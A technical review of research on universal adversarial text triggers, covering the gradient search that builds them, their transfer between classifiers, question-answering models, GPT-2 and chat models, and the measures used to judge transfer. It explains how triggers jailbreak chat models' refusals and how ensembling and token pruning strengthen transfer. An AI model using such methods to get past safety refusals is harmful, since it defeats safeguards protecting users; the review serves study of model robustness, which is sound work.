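# Transfer of universal text triggers across models, embeddings and architectures

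## What is a universal text trigger, and what does it mean for one to transfer?

A universal text trigger is a short sequence of tokens that, when added to almost any input, pushes a language-processing model towards one chosen output. Tokens are the units of text a model reads, which can be whole words, word fragments or single characters, depending on the model. A trigger of a few tokens can make a classifier label positive film reviews as negative, or make a question-answering system return the same wrong answer to many different questions. Many triggers are gibberish because a search program assembles them token by token without favouring text that makes sense.

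Triggers interest researchers partly as a security problem, because anyone can copy and paste a trigger once someone with access to a model has found it. They are also useful for analysis, because a sequence that works whatever text surrounds it reveals a general pattern in the model's behavior, whereas an ordinary adversarial example might reveal only an oddity of one sentence. Triggers matter more in both respects if those found on one model also work on others. In 2019 the first broad study reported some transfer on every task it tried, and from 2023 a related search method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), produced token sequences that stop chat models from refusing harmful requests. The existence of triggers is much better established than how far they transfer between models, or why.

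### The objective and the search

Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, defined a trigger as the solution to a minimization problem, which in simpler notation reads:

$$a^{*} = \arg\min_{a}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\big[\mathcal{L}\big(y_{\text{target}},\, f(a; x)\big)\big]$$

Here $f$ is the model, $x$ is an input text, and $D$ is the distribution that inputs come from, in practice a dataset. The token sequence $a$ is a candidate trigger, and the semicolon means it is prepended to the input. The label the attacker wants is $y_{\text{target}}$. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ falls as the model gives that label a higher probability, $\mathbb{E}$ averages the loss over the inputs, and arg min picks the sequence with the lowest average loss, which is the trigger $a^{*}$. With one fixed text in place of $x$ and no average, the formula describes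 an ordinary adversarial example built for a single input.

"Any input" therefore means any input from $D$, and $D$ can be narrow. Wallace and colleagues ran separate searches for positive reviews, for negative reviews, and for each of "why", "who", "when" and "where" questions, so each trigger only had to work on one class of input. The formula also includes only one model, $f$. Lowering the loss on $f$ doesn't constrain how other models respond, so transfer is a by-product of the search and needs its own explanation.

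Solving the problem exactly would mean trying every possible token sequence, and because tokens are discrete, a word can't be adjusted slightly the way a pixel can. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) had introduced a shortcut for changing single characters, which Wallace and colleagues adapted. The search begins with filler, such as "the" repeated three times, in front of a batch of inputs. The model looks up each trigger token in its embedding table, which holds one vector (a list of numbers) for every token in the vocabulary. One backward pass through the model then gives the gradient $\nabla_{\mathbf{e}_i}\mathcal{L}$, which measures how fast the loss, averaged over the batch, changes as each number in the vector $\mathbf{e}_i$ of the $i$-th trigger token changes. For a candidate replacement with vector $\mathbf{e}'$, the product $(\mathbf{e}'-\mathbf{e}_i)^\top\nabla_{\mathbf{e}_i}\mathcal{L}$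 estimates how much the swap would change the loss, so the program can rank the whole vocabulary without running the model once per word. It then runs the model on the best-ranked candidates, keeps those with the lowest loss, and moves to the next position. The ranking is fitted only to the model under attack, because the candidate vectors come from that model's embedding table and the gradient is a direction in the same space. A second model may have quite different vectors for the same words, or split the same text into different tokens.

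### Universality over inputs, transfer over models

A trigger is universal if it works on many inputs to the same model, and it transfers if it works on a model that wasn't used to find it. The model used in the search is the source model, and the model the trigger is then used on is the target model. The search needs white-box access to the source model, meaning access to its gradients, but the target can be a black box because the attacker doesn't need its gradients.

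The literature does not always distinguish the two properties. In the title *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* (Meade, Patel and Reddy, 2024), the second "universal" refers to models, not inputs. The paper reports triggers that were universal across inputs but did not transfer. Meade, Patel and Reddy used GCG to optimize triggers on open chat models such as Vicuna-7B, which was trained on the answers of a larger chat model. Most triggers optimized on models of this kind also worked on unseen unsafe instructions from five domains. But triggers optimized on Vicuna-7B, alone or with related models, produced on average no increase in harmful answers from Llama2-7B-Chat, whose training included preference optimization.

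An attack can also transfer without being universal. Before anyone had found universal perturbations, image recognition researchers computed a separate pattern of pixel changes for each image of a handwritten digit, and these patterns also fooled networks other than the one they came from.

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, then looked for both properties at once, and their experiment is the model for the later work on text. For each of six network architectures, they searched for a single faint pattern that changes the predicted label of most photographs, then tried each pattern on all six. They measured the fooling rate, the share of 50,000 test photographs whose predicted label changed. The pattern computed for VGG-19 fooled that network on 77.8% of images and the other five on between 53.6% (GoogLeNet) and 73.5% (the closely related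 VGG-16). Transfer was not symmetrical. VGG-19's pattern fooled the smaller VGG-F on 64.0% of images, but VGG-F's pattern fooled VGG-19 on only 42.1%. In a separate test on one of the networks, a universal pattern fooled it on 85% of images and random noise of the same size on 10%, so disturbance alone is unlikely to explain the rates between networks.

All six networks had been trained on the same collection of photographs, ImageNet. In *Fast Feature Fool*, Mopuri and Garg (2017) tested patterns made by this method for ImageNet networks on the same architectures trained on photographs of places instead. The fooling rate changed by 19 percentage points for VGG-16 and by about 25 for GoogLeNet. Mopuri and Garg attributed this to the patterns' dependence on the original data. Shared architecture was therefore not enough to preserve the full effect, and shared training data is one candidate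 explanation for transfer in text as well.

Tokenization and embedding further complicate the transfer of text triggers. Image networks all take pixels as input, so an adversarial image pattern reaches the target model in the same form the search produced. A text trigger is passed on as a string of characters, and the target model splits that string into its own tokens and looks them up in its own embedding table.

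### Three tasks and the models that perform them

Most of the early evidence on transfer comes from three tasks. The simplest is sentiment analysis, in which a model decides whether a film review is positive or negative. The usual dataset is the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), introduced by Socher, Perelygin and colleagues (2013) in *Recursive Deep Models for Semantic Compositionality Over a Sentiment Treebank*. It has labels for 11,855 sentences and for 215,154 phrases inside them. The trigger goes in front of the review. Wallace and colleagues barred the search from using sentiment words, because adding "amazing" to a negative review changes its meaning and shows little about the model.

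Natural language inference is the task of deciding how a second sentence, the hypothesis, relates to a first, the premise. The hypothesis may follow from the premise (entailment), conflict with it (contradiction), or do neither (neutral). *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) introduced the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), which contains about 570,000 such pairs. Crowd workers read the caption of a photograph and were asked to write one new caption that was definitely true, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. For a caption about two dogs running through a field, the paper's examples are animals outdoors (entailment), puppies chasing a stick (neutral) and pets sitting on a couch (contradiction). A trigger for this task is a single word placed before the hypothesis.

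The third task is question answering on the Stanford Question Answering Dataset (SQuAD). *SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) contains 107,785 questions on 536 Wikipedia articles, and the answer to each is a stretch of the accompanying passage. For example, a model asked what causes precipitation to fall should pick out "gravity" from a paragraph on meteorology. To make a SQuAD trigger, the attacker first chooses an answer to plant, and a search then chooses the tokens around it. The attacker places the whole sequence in front of the passage. Wallace and colleagues counted a success only when the model returned exactly the planted answer.

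The models in these experiments differ first in how they turn text into numbers. Some use fixed word vectors, one per word. *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (2013) introduced the method behind word2vec, which trains a simple classifier to predict which words occur near a given word and keeps the vectors it learns. Related words, such as "school" and "university", end up with similar vectors. *GloVe* (Pennington, Socher and Manning, 2014) provides another widely used set of fixed vectors. In both sets, "bank" has the same vector whether the sentence is about money or a river.

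ELMo, from *Deep contextualized word representations* (2018), computes each word's vector from the whole sentence, so "bank" gets a different vector in each sentence. It starts from the word's characters and passes them through a language model that runs over the sentence in both directions. The search described above does not work on ELMo because there is no fixed table of word vectors to rank. When Wallace and colleagues attacked an ELMo model directly, they instead searched over characters, whose vectors do not depend on context.

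Character input also affects transfer because models handle rare words differently. A model with a word table has to treat every word outside its vocabulary as the same "unknown" token, whereas Ebrahimi and colleagues point out that a character-based model builds a vector for any string. A rare word that drives a trigger on one model can therefore become an "unknown" token on another. Sub-word models fall between these two. GPT-2, for example, uses byte pair encoding, which breaks text into fragments, and swapping one fragment can change how its neighbours split. Wallace and colleagues re-split the trigger after each swap and found that this rarely disturbed the search, because their sub-word triggers had only three to six tokens.

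The second difference is architecture, and four names recur:

- ESIM (Enhanced Sequential Inference Model) compares premise and hypothesis with LSTMs, recurrent networks that process words in order.
- Decomposable Attention does the same task by attention, which weights the words of one sentence against the words of the other.
- BiDAF (Bidirectional Attention Flow) answers questions by applying attention from question to passage and from passage to question.
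- QANet answers questions with convolutions, which combine neighbouring words, and self-attention, which relates words across the whole text.

To find a trigger that transfers, an attacker can use ensemble optimization, which searches for one trigger that lowers the summed or averaged loss of several source models. The hope is that such a trigger will depend less on the quirks of any one model. For SNLI, Wallace and colleagues averaged the gradients of ESIM and Decomposable Attention, both with GloVe vectors, and kept a version of Decomposable Attention with ELMo vectors as the black-box target. For SQuAD, they used two copies of BiDAF trained with different random seeds. The source models need a common set of tokens so that their gradients refer to the same token swaps. Meade and colleagues could not combine Gemma or Starling models with Llama2 models because the tokenizers differed.

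### How to measure transfer

The simplest measure of transfer is the drop in accuracy, which is the target model's accuracy on clean inputs minus its accuracy with the trigger added. It suits sentiment and inference tasks, where every input has a correct label. Song, Yu and colleagues (2020) used it in *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* to report transfer between two kinds of sentiment classifier. But the drop doesn't show which wrong label the model chose, so in a task with three labels it can hide whether the model gave the label the attacker intended or just made more errors of any kind.

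The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of inputs on which the trigger produces the output the attacker wants. For SQuAD, that output is the planted phrase. For chat models, Meade and colleagues count the share of unsafe instructions that receive a harmful answer, as judged by a second model. The raw rate can mislead because some models produce the target output even without a trigger. On AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests, Koala-7B answered 32% harmfully with no trigger, while Llama2-7B-Chat answered none. An ASR of 32% would therefore mean that the trigger had failed completely on Koala but had seriously compromised Llama2.

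ΔASR is the attack success rate with the trigger minus the rate without it. Meade and colleagues set negative values to zero, so a trigger that makes a model refuse more often scores the same as one that does nothing. As a result, chance can push an average over several triggers up but never below zero. Small values also deserve caution because the study's main comparison used the 25 instructions on which the triggers had been optimized, so a single changed answer changes the rate by 4 percentage points.

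Triggers of different strength can be compared by dividing each one's success rate on the target model by its rate on the source model. In the image experiment, ResNet-152's pattern fooled its own network on 84.0% of images and VGG-19 on 45.5%, a ratio of 0.54. VGG-19's pattern fooled its own network less often, on 77.8% of images, but had a higher ratio, 0.69, on GoogLeNet. The ratio can exceed 1, as it does for a few of the 2019 triggers, and it becomes unstable when the trigger barely works on its source model.

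An invented example shows how far these measures can part company. Suppose a trigger is tried on 100 inputs to each of two models.

| Model | Output sought, with trigger | Output sought, without trigger | ΔASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 60% | 5% | 55 points |
| Target | 20% | 18% | 2 points |

After subtracting the baseline, the trigger adds 2 points on the target and 55 on the source, so less than 4% of the original effect transfers. The 2-point difference is two inputs out of a hundred, which could easily be due to chance. Someone looking only at the raw figures might report moderate transfer, because the target rate of 20% is a third of the source rate.

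A no-trigger baseline doesn't show whether the optimized tokens caused the effect or whether any added text would have done the same. Testing that requires a control that adds either random words of the same length or only the obvious part of the trigger. Wallace and colleagues ran the second kind for SQuAD, placing only the planted answer before the passage. For "why" questions, BiDAF returned the planted phrase 0.6% of the time. For "when" questions, where the planted phrase was a date, BiDAF returned it 28.6% of the time and the ELMo-based target 26.5%. A date in front of the passage is already a plausible answer to a "when" question, so a "when" trigger has transferred only to the extent that it beats this control.

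## What happened in 2019 when triggers were moved to other models?

Wallace and colleagues state in their abstract that their triggers transfer to other models "for all tasks we consider". They had in mind an attacker who cannot see inside the target model but can train their own model on similar data, optimize a trigger on it, and use the trigger against the target. They studied sentiment analysis, natural language inference, question answering and open-ended text generation with GPT-2, and reported transfer tests for three of these four tasks.

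| Task | Source model | Target model | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural language inference | ESIM and Decomposable Attention (DA), both with GloVe | DA with ELMo | Embedding |
| Question answering | BiDAF with GloVe | QANet | Architecture |
| Question answering | BiDAF with GloVe | BiDAF with ELMo | Embedding and tokenization |
| Question answering | BiDAF with GloVe | BiDAF with character-level convolutions | Embedding and tokenization |
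| Text generation | GPT-2, 117 million parameters | GPT-2, 345 million parameters | Size |

Sentiment analysis is absent because the paper gives no transfer result for it. No row lists a difference in training data because the source and target models for each task were trained on the same dataset. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge this and leave triggers that work across datasets to future work. Their experiments therefore test only changes in embedding, architecture or size.

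### Sentiment analysis

Wallace and colleagues attacked two sentiment classifiers, one using word2vec vectors and the other ELMo. Both were LSTMs that read each review in both directions. Adding three words to the front of each review cut the word2vec classifier's accuracy on positive reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%, and a different three cut its accuracy on negative reviews from 86.6% to 23.6%. For the ELMo classifier, they ran new searches, choosing characters instead of whole words, to find one four-character nonsense word for each type of review. Accuracy fell from 89.1% to 51.5% on positive reviews and from 90.1% to 52.2% on negative ones.

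They report no test of one classifier's trigger on the other. Two successful white-box attacks show that both classifiers have weaknesses, but the weaknesses could be unrelated. The nonsense words would be poor candidates for transfer anyway, since a model with a word table would probably map each one to its "unknown" token.

Singla, Parekh and colleagues ran the missing test on the same two kinds of classifier in *MINIMAL* (2021). Their search uses no real reviews. It first builds strings of words that the classifier confidently labels as positive or negative, then optimizes a three-word trigger on those strings. One trigger optimized on the word2vec classifier cut that classifier's accuracy on positive reviews from 93.6% to 9.6%, and the ELMo classifier's from 86.2% to 32%. On negative reviews, another trigger cut the word2vec classifier's accuracy from 80.3% to 8.1% and the ELMo classifier's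 from 86.9% to 35%. The ELMo classifier's drop was about 65% as large as the word2vec classifier's on positive reviews and about 72% as large on negative ones.

The figure for positive reviews is weaker evidence than it looks because the trigger contains the word "useless" twice, which any competent sentiment classifier should treat as negative. Singla and colleagues had removed a list of sentiment words from the search vocabulary, as the 2019 study did, but "useless" still appeared. The trigger for negative reviews consists of "compassionately" and two surnames, so its ordinary meaning is less likely to explain its effect on the ELMo classifier. These results make the abstract's claim plausible for sentiment analysis, but the 2019 paper doesn't establish it.

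### Natural language inference: one word, a new embedding

For natural language inference, Wallace and colleagues ran their joint search on ESIM and DA over SNLI's development set, then measured how the five best single words for each true label affected accuracy on the test set. The table gives accuracy in percent and the drop in percentage points, both averaged over the five words.

| True label | Measure | ESIM (source) | DA (source) | DA with ELMo (target) |
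|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | Accuracy without trigger | 89.49 | 89.46 | 90.88 |
| | Average drop | 88.69 | 88.96 | 90.25 |
| | Accuracy left | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| Neutral | Accuracy without trigger | 84.62 | 79.71 | 83.04 |
| | Average drop | 80.85 | 63.66 | 64.07 |
| | Accuracy left | 3.77 | 16.05 | 18.97 |
| Contradiction | Accuracy without trigger | 86.31 | 84.80 | 85.17 |
| | Average drop | 8.02 | 18.17 | 19.42 |
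| | Accuracy left | 78.29 | 66.63 | 65.75 |

On entailment pairs, the triggers transfer almost completely. With the word "nobody", ESIM classifies 0.03% of the pairs correctly, the GloVe version of DA 0.15% and the ELMo version 0.50%. Accuracy is at most 1.6% for all three models with any of the five words. The search ranked candidate words by their GloVe vectors, but ELMo has no such table of fixed vectors, so the effect must depend on something more general than accidents in the GloVe vectors.

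Wallace and colleagues write that the ELMo model's accuracy "degrades the most", although the search never targeted it. This is correct for entailment but means little, because all three models end up near zero. The size of each drop therefore depends mainly on the model's starting accuracy, and the ELMo model started highest. After the attack, it is still slightly more accurate than the GloVe version of DA, at 0.63% against 0.50%.

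The claim is false for neutral pairs. ESIM loses 80.85 points and the ELMo model loses 64.07, and the ELMo model keeps the highest accuracy of the three. It loses 0.41 points more than the GloVe version of DA, but again it started higher. Results vary a good deal between trigger words. "Sleeping" reduces accuracy to 15.84% for the GloVe version and 28.86% for the ELMo version, while "nothing" reduces it to 23.61% and 14.63%.

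Contradiction pairs were the only class where the held-out model both lost the most accuracy and ended with the lowest, and the attack on that class was weak against every model. The best trigger words lowered accuracy by an average of 8 points for ESIM and 18 to 19 points for the two DA models. When the search found only weak triggers for a class on the source models, those triggers also had limited effect on the target model.

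The test is narrower than the three models suggest, because the held-out model has the same architecture as one of the source models and differs from it in the embedding. Averaging the gradients of ESIM and DA also favours words that work on both architectures, so the experiment cannot show how well a trigger found on one architecture would work on the other.

Singla and colleagues optimized trigger words on ESIM alone and then tested them on DA, with GloVe vectors in both models. Most of the words that made ESIM fail on entailment pairs also made DA fail. "Nobody" cut accuracy to 0.06% on ESIM and 0.18% on DA, and "cats" cut it to 0.69% and 0.7%. But "whatsoever", which cut ESIM to 0.6%, cut DA only to 43%. The gap could be even wider on neutral pairs, where "orangutan" cut ESIM from 88% to 12% but left DA at 75%, a few points below its normal accuracy. Singla and colleagues conclude that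 the triggers transfer "remarkably well", which is fair for most of them. However, an attacker who tested only on ESIM could not have known that "cats" would transfer better than "whatsoever", because both cut ESIM's accuracy to below 1%.

The 2019 measurements show only a limited amount about the target because Wallace and colleagues break down the wrong answers by label only for the GloVe version of DA. In that version, "nobody" makes the model label 99.43% of entailment pairs as contradictions, while "sad" and "championship" each make it label at least 94% of them as neutral. The ELMo version probably behaves similarly, but the paper gives no figures for it.

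The paper also has no control in which a random word precedes the hypothesis. The contradiction results partly fill this gap. The three models still classified 61% to 80% of contradiction pairs correctly when the hypothesis was preceded by a word the search had chosen to cause errors, so adding a word does not by itself make these models fail. Their near-total failure on entailment pairs must depend more on which word is added.

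### Question answering: what the trigger adds to the planted answer

The question-answering experiment varies the architecture as well as the embedding. Wallace and colleagues optimized one trigger for each of four question types on a deliberately simple BiDAF model, which used GloVe vectors and lowercased all its input. They ran the search on 2,000 examples held out from SQuAD's training data. They then placed each trigger in front of the passages in the development set and tested it on three models that were not used in the search. One was QANet, which has a different architecture. The other two were BiDAF models, one with ELMo embeddings and one that builds word vectors with convolutions over characters.

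The planted answers were a violent phrase for "why" questions, a politician's name for "who", "January 2014" for "when" and "New York" for "where". Each cell in the table below shows the attack success rate with the full trigger, the rate for the control with only the planted answer, and the first rate minus the second. Both rates are percentages, and the number of questions is in brackets.

| Question type | BiDAF (source) | QANet | BiDAF with ELMo | BiDAF with characters |
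|---|---|---|---|---|
| Why (155) | 31.6 − 0.6 = 31.0 | 14.2 − 3.2 = 11.0 | 49.7 − 12.9 = 36.8 | 20.6 − 0.0 = 20.6 |
| Who (1,109) | 48.3 − 13.8 = 34.5 | 21.9 − 14.5 = 7.4 | 4.2 − 1.0 = 3.2 | 15.4 − 10.4 = 5.0 |
| When (713) | 44.0 − 28.6 = 15.4 | 20.8 − 19.2 = 1.6 | 31.4 − 26.5 = 4.9 | 18.0 − 7.7 = 10.3 |
| Where (478) | 46.7 − 16.9 = 29.8 | 9.4 − 5.4 = 4.0 | 5.9 − 0.6 = 5.3 | 9.4 − 0.2 = 9.2 |

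Wallace and colleagues write that the triggers "readily transfer" to these models but somewhat overfit to BiDAF. On every target model, the optimized words improve on what the planted answer achieves alone, but usually not by much. They add less than 10 points in eight of the twelve tests on target models, compared with between 15 and 35 points on the source model.

The "when" trigger succeeds for 20.8% of questions on QANet, nearly half its rate on BiDAF, but the bare date succeeds for 19.2%. The optimized words therefore account for about 11 of 713 questions, which could be chance, and their effect on QANet is a tenth of their effect on BiDAF. Without the bare date as a control, the result would look like moderate transfer.

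The "why" trigger, however, works better on the ELMo model than on the model it came from, at 49.7% against 31.6%. Some of that is due to the planted phrase, which the ELMo model returns for 12.9% of "why" questions even without the trigger's other words. But those other words still add more on the ELMo model, 36.8 points against 31.0. The ELMo model gave the planted answer to 77 of the 155 questions with the full trigger and to 20 with the phrase alone, a difference too large to put down to chance.

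A trigger can therefore have a larger effect on a target than on its source, although the search was not designed to produce this. The ELMo model was also the most accurate of the four on clean questions, answering 71.6% of them exactly right, compared with 63.5% for the source. But "why" questions were hard for all four models. Without a trigger, the ELMo model answered 44.5% of these exactly right, so with the trigger it gave the planted answer more often than it normally gave the correct one.

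General accuracy doesn't explain the pattern, since the same ELMo model was nearly immune to the "who" trigger, at 4.2%. Such differences may arise because the models rely to different degrees on matching a phrase to the question word, which Wallace and colleagues found that BiDAF does.

The figures also don't support a firm ranking of the targets. Averaged over the four question types, the optimized words add 12.6 points on the ELMo model, 11.3 on the character model and 6.0 on QANet. But the ELMo model's apparent lead depends on the trigger for "why" questions, the smallest set. Without it, the ELMo model's average falls to 4.5, about the same as QANet's 4.3.

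Wallace and colleagues also replaced the planted answers and kept the surrounding words. On BiDAF the success rate changed little for "when" and "where", fell for "who" from 48.3% to 40.8%, and rose for "why" from 31.6% to 44.5%. An attacker can therefore reuse the surrounding words with different answers. The paper reports this test only for the source model, so it is unknown whether the surrounding words also work with new answers on other models.

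### Optimizing on two copies of BiDAF

To reduce overfitting, Wallace and colleagues trained a second BiDAF model that differed from the first only in its random seed, and searched for triggers on both models together. The seed sets the starting weights and other random choices in training, so the two models ended up with different parameters despite sharing a design and training data.

For "why" questions, the joint search returned the same trigger as before. The table shows how success rates changed for the other three question types, in percent.

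| Question type | BiDAF (source) | QANet | BiDAF with ELMo | BiDAF with characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who | 48.3 → 34.4 | 21.9 → 28.9 | 4.2 → 7.3 | 15.4 → 33.5 |
| When | 44.0 → 39.4 | 20.8 → 25.1 | 31.4 → 24.8 | 18.0 → 18.4 |
| Where | 46.7 → 42.9 | 9.4 → 14.4 | 5.9 → 30.7 | 9.4 → 8.4 |

The triggers became weaker on the original BiDAF model in all three cases and stronger in seven of the nine tests on target models, as one would expect if the search had dropped some features specific to the original model. The average over those nine tests rose from 15.2% to 21.3%, but more than three quarters of that gain came from two tests, "where" on the ELMo model and "who" on the character model. The gains were steadiest on QANet, at between 4 and 7 points each.

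The clearest failure was the "when" trigger on the ELMo model, where the success rate fell from 31.4% to 24.8%, below the 26.5% that the date achieves without the optimized words. Averaged over the three targets, the ensemble improved transfer for "who" and "where" but lowered the rate for "when" from 23.4% to 22.8%, although Wallace and colleagues say that it improves transfer for every question type except "why". The "where" trigger also lost a percentage point on the character model.

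The evidence that the second copy of BiDAF caused the improvement is weaker than the table suggests, because the paper gives only one trigger per question type for each kind of search. Searches from different random starting points reached a similar loss, which Wallace and colleagues take as a sign that many effective triggers exist. Triggers that work equally well on the source model may transfer very differently, as the ESIM words did. Separating the effect of the ensemble from luck would require comparing several triggers from the single model with several from the pair, which the paper doesn't do.

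The sharpest rise shows how much a trigger's exact wording can matter. Both "where" triggers include "New York", but the one from the single model uses the word "where" twice and the one from the pair uses it four times. The ELMo model might be responding to the repetition, and the next experiment gives this some support.

### Deleting tokens from a finished trigger

Wallace and colleagues removed tokens from the finished question-answering triggers. Removing any single token lowered the success rate on the GloVe-based BiDAF model, but removing certain tokens raised it on the ELMo model. They kept the best shortened version of each trigger, which gave the following results on the ELMo model, in percent.

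| Question type | Planted answer alone | Full trigger | Shortened trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why | 12.9 | 49.7 | 72.9 |
| Who | 1.0 | 7.3 | 9.5 |
| When | 26.5 | 31.4 | 42.8 |
| Where | 0.6 | 30.7 | 51.3 |

The "when" row uses the trigger from the single BiDAF model, and the "who" and "where" rows use triggers from the pair, because the wording of the shortened versions matches these triggers.

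Removing only the word "known", a semicolon and a colon from the "why" trigger raised its success rate by 23 points. This is direct evidence that the trigger had overfitted to the source model. The search had kept those tokens because they lowered the loss on BiDAF, but on the ELMo model they interfered with the rest of the trigger. The trigger fit one model too closely, much as a machine learning model can fit its training examples too closely. A full trigger's transfer rate can therefore understate how vulnerable the target is, since the trigger may contain tokens that work on the target alongside others that interfere with them.

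The shortened "where" trigger consists only of the planted answer and the word "where", repeated. It reaches 51.3% on the ELMo model, more than either full "where" trigger achieved on BiDAF. This suggests that part of what transfers is a general response to the question word. Shortening barely improved the "who" trigger, so the ELMo model seems to resist that attack for some reason other than surplus tokens.

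These figures are not comparable to the earlier ones, because Wallace and colleagues had to query the ELMo model repeatedly and compare success rates to find the best deletions. The attack was still black-box, since they used no gradients from the target, but they did use its answers to help choose the trigger. In the strict sense, only the 49.7% measures transfer. An attacker who could not test versions on the target would not have known which tokens to remove, and would have seen every removal weaken the trigger on BiDAF.

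The paper describes no separate set of questions for choosing the deletions, so selection may explain a little of the shortened triggers' success. The effect is probably small for "why", where only a handful of tokens surround the planted answer and the gain is 23 points. How the trigger was chosen matters more for understanding the study's headline claim, made in the abstract, that triggers cause 72% of "why" questions to receive the violent answer. The only matching result in the paper is this one, from a trigger that Wallace and colleagues optimized on one model and then adjusted by testing it on another.

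### Text generation: from a smaller GPT-2 to a larger one

GPT-2 continues a text by predicting one token after another, so there is no fixed label to attack. A good language model also adapts its continuation to the user's text, which makes it unrealistic to demand the same output every time. Wallace and colleagues therefore targeted a kind of content, searching for a sequence of six sub-word tokens that raised the probability of a set of racist texts. At first they used racist tweets as targets and other tweets as the user's input. Later they found that thirty racist statements they wrote themselves, with no user input, gave similar results.

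The researchers searched for the trigger on the 117-million-parameter version of GPT-2, then gave the trigger by itself to that model and to the 345-million-parameter version. They drew 100 samples from each model and labelled them by hand.

| Label | 117M (source) | 345M (target) |
|---|---|---|
| Explicitly racist | 63% | 58% |
| About race but not offensive | 20% | 18% |
| Offensive but not racist | 25% | 21% |
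| Neither | 2% | 3% |
| Total | 110% | 100% |

With 100 samples per model, a 5-point difference in the rate of explicit racism could easily be chance. The trigger seems to have kept most or all of its effect, and Wallace and colleagues observe that the larger model's racist text was also more fluent.

The source model's figures contain an unexplained error. Each sample was supposed to have one label, but the shares add up to 110%. According to the paper's text, 98% of the samples were about race, offensive or both. That fits the 2% in the last category, so the extra 10 points are somewhere in the other three. If they were all in the first, the source's rate would be 53%, a little below the target's. Either way, the two models behaved similarly. Wallace and colleagues also acknowledge that the labels are a matter of judgement.

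The control experiment suggests that the optimized tokens matter. The trigger ends with the name of a racial group, its one clearly meaningful word. Given that word alone, GPT-2 produced explicit racism in 2% of 100 samples. Replacing it with another group's name while keeping the other tokens still led to racist text. The paper reports no separate control for the larger model, so the 58% has no baseline of its own.

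Moving a trigger between these two models is also an easy test of transfer, because they belong to the same family and share a basic architecture, training data and a tokenizer. With the same tokenizer, the larger model splits the trigger into exactly the tokens that the search selected. The larger model learned its own embedding table, so the trigger does not depend on the smaller model's precise vectors. But the result comes from a single trigger, and it does not show whether such a trigger would still work with a different tokenizer or different training text.

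Two later sources report that GPT-2 triggers also worked on other models, but neither gives success rates. Subhash, Bialas and colleagues (2023) report in *Why do universal adversarial attacks work on large language models?* that the 2019 trigger produced racist text "off the shelf" when given to OPT-350M, an open language model from outside the GPT-2 family. A blog post from the OpenAI Scholars program, *universal adversarial triggers* (2020), describes a replication of the 2019 attacks and reports that triggers also worked on the much larger GPT-3 with "slightly decreased accuracy". The post does not include a comparison with untriggered text.

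## Which differences between models weaken transfer most?

The 2019 experiments rarely changed just one thing about a model. For example, replacing GloVe with ELMo changes the embedding, the input units and the pretraining together, so if a trigger then works less well, any of the three could be responsible. Later studies separate these factors better, but the most carefully controlled comparison used attacks other than triggers.

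### A controlled comparison of 63 models

*On the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks against Neural Text Classifier* (Yuan, Zheng and colleagues, 2020) compares 63 text classifiers. Most are LSTMs, bidirectional LSTMs or convolutional networks with one to six layers. They take words, characters or both as input, and the word-based models start from random vectors or from fixed GloVe, word2vec or fastText vectors. The pool also contains BERT and two relatives, RoBERTa and ALBERT. BERT is a transformer, a network built around self-attention. Its developers pretrained it to fill in hidden words in a large body of text, and users train it further on a particular task.

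The attacks replace words in a text with synonyms until the source model changes its answer. One chooses the replacements greedily, and the other uses a genetic algorithm, which evolves a population of altered texts. Yuan and colleagues attacked 1,000 test texts from a dataset of film reviews and 1,000 from AG News, a dataset of news stories sorted by topic. For each source model, they took 500 altered texts that had fooled it and counted how many also fooled each of the other models.

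Some models are easier to fool than others whatever the source of the attack, so these raw rates can mislead. In *Universal Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers* (2019), Behjati, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues searched for universal triggers on three kinds of LSTM trained on AG News. A single word cut a plain LSTM's accuracy from 93% to 50%, but the word they found for a bidirectional LSTM cut its accuracy only from 93% to 89%. With three words, both models fell below 29%. They attacked each model separately, so these results don't measure transfer. But if a one-word trigger from the plain LSTM had lowered the bidirectional LSTM's accuracy by only 4 points, it would have looked like a failure to transfer, even though a direct attack did no better.

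Yuan and colleagues corrected for this by training two copies of each target model from different random starting points. They measured how often texts altered to fool one copy also fooled the other, and used this as the target's base rate. The table shows how many percentage points, on average, the success rate fell below the base rate when each factor changed.

| Factor changed | News, greedy | News, genetic | Reviews, greedy | Reviews, genetic |
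|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokenization | 28.6 | 3.0 | 28.5 | 4.9 |
| Architecture | 19.7 | 1.8 | 14.5 | 2.1 |
| Embedding | 8.5 | 1.5 | 11.4 | 1.5 |
| Capacity (number of layers) | 6.6 | 1.3 | 4.5 | 1.1 |

The order is the same in all four columns, but the size of the drops depends heavily on the attack. With the genetic attack, every drop is below 5 points, and the drops for embedding and capacity differ by less than half a point. The paper gives no error margins for these averages, so that last difference may be due to chance.

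The attacks are also input-specific, because the search builds a new set of replacements for each text. A trigger has to work on a whole class of texts, so it has less room to exploit how one model processes one sentence and might lose less effectiveness when transferred to another model. The finding about tokenization applies most directly to triggers, because the target model tokenizes them just as it does synonyms.

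Yuan and colleagues also derived an attack that doesn't depend on the input. They used six models from the pool to find general replacement rules, such as changing "average" to "mediocre" in positive reviews, and applied the same rules to every text, altering up to 30% of its words. Averaged over all 63 models, the rules succeeded on 69% of news stories and 88% of film reviews, without any queries to the target. Against BERT, the rates were 33% and 58%. Rules found in the same way for SNLI succeeded on 68% to 74% of pairs against three models from outside the pool. Rules that apply to any input can therefore transfer between very different models. But the paper doesn't compare the factors for these rules, so the ranking in the table applies only to the input-specific attacks.

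### Embedding

Changing from one set of fixed word vectors to another makes little difference to transfer. In the greedy attack on news stories, texts altered to fool models with GloVe vectors fooled other GloVe models 50% of the time and models that started from word2vec, fastText or random vectors 48% to 49% of the time. The drop was somewhat larger from word2vec to GloVe: texts made on word2vec models fooled other word2vec models 47% of the time but GloVe models only 41%.

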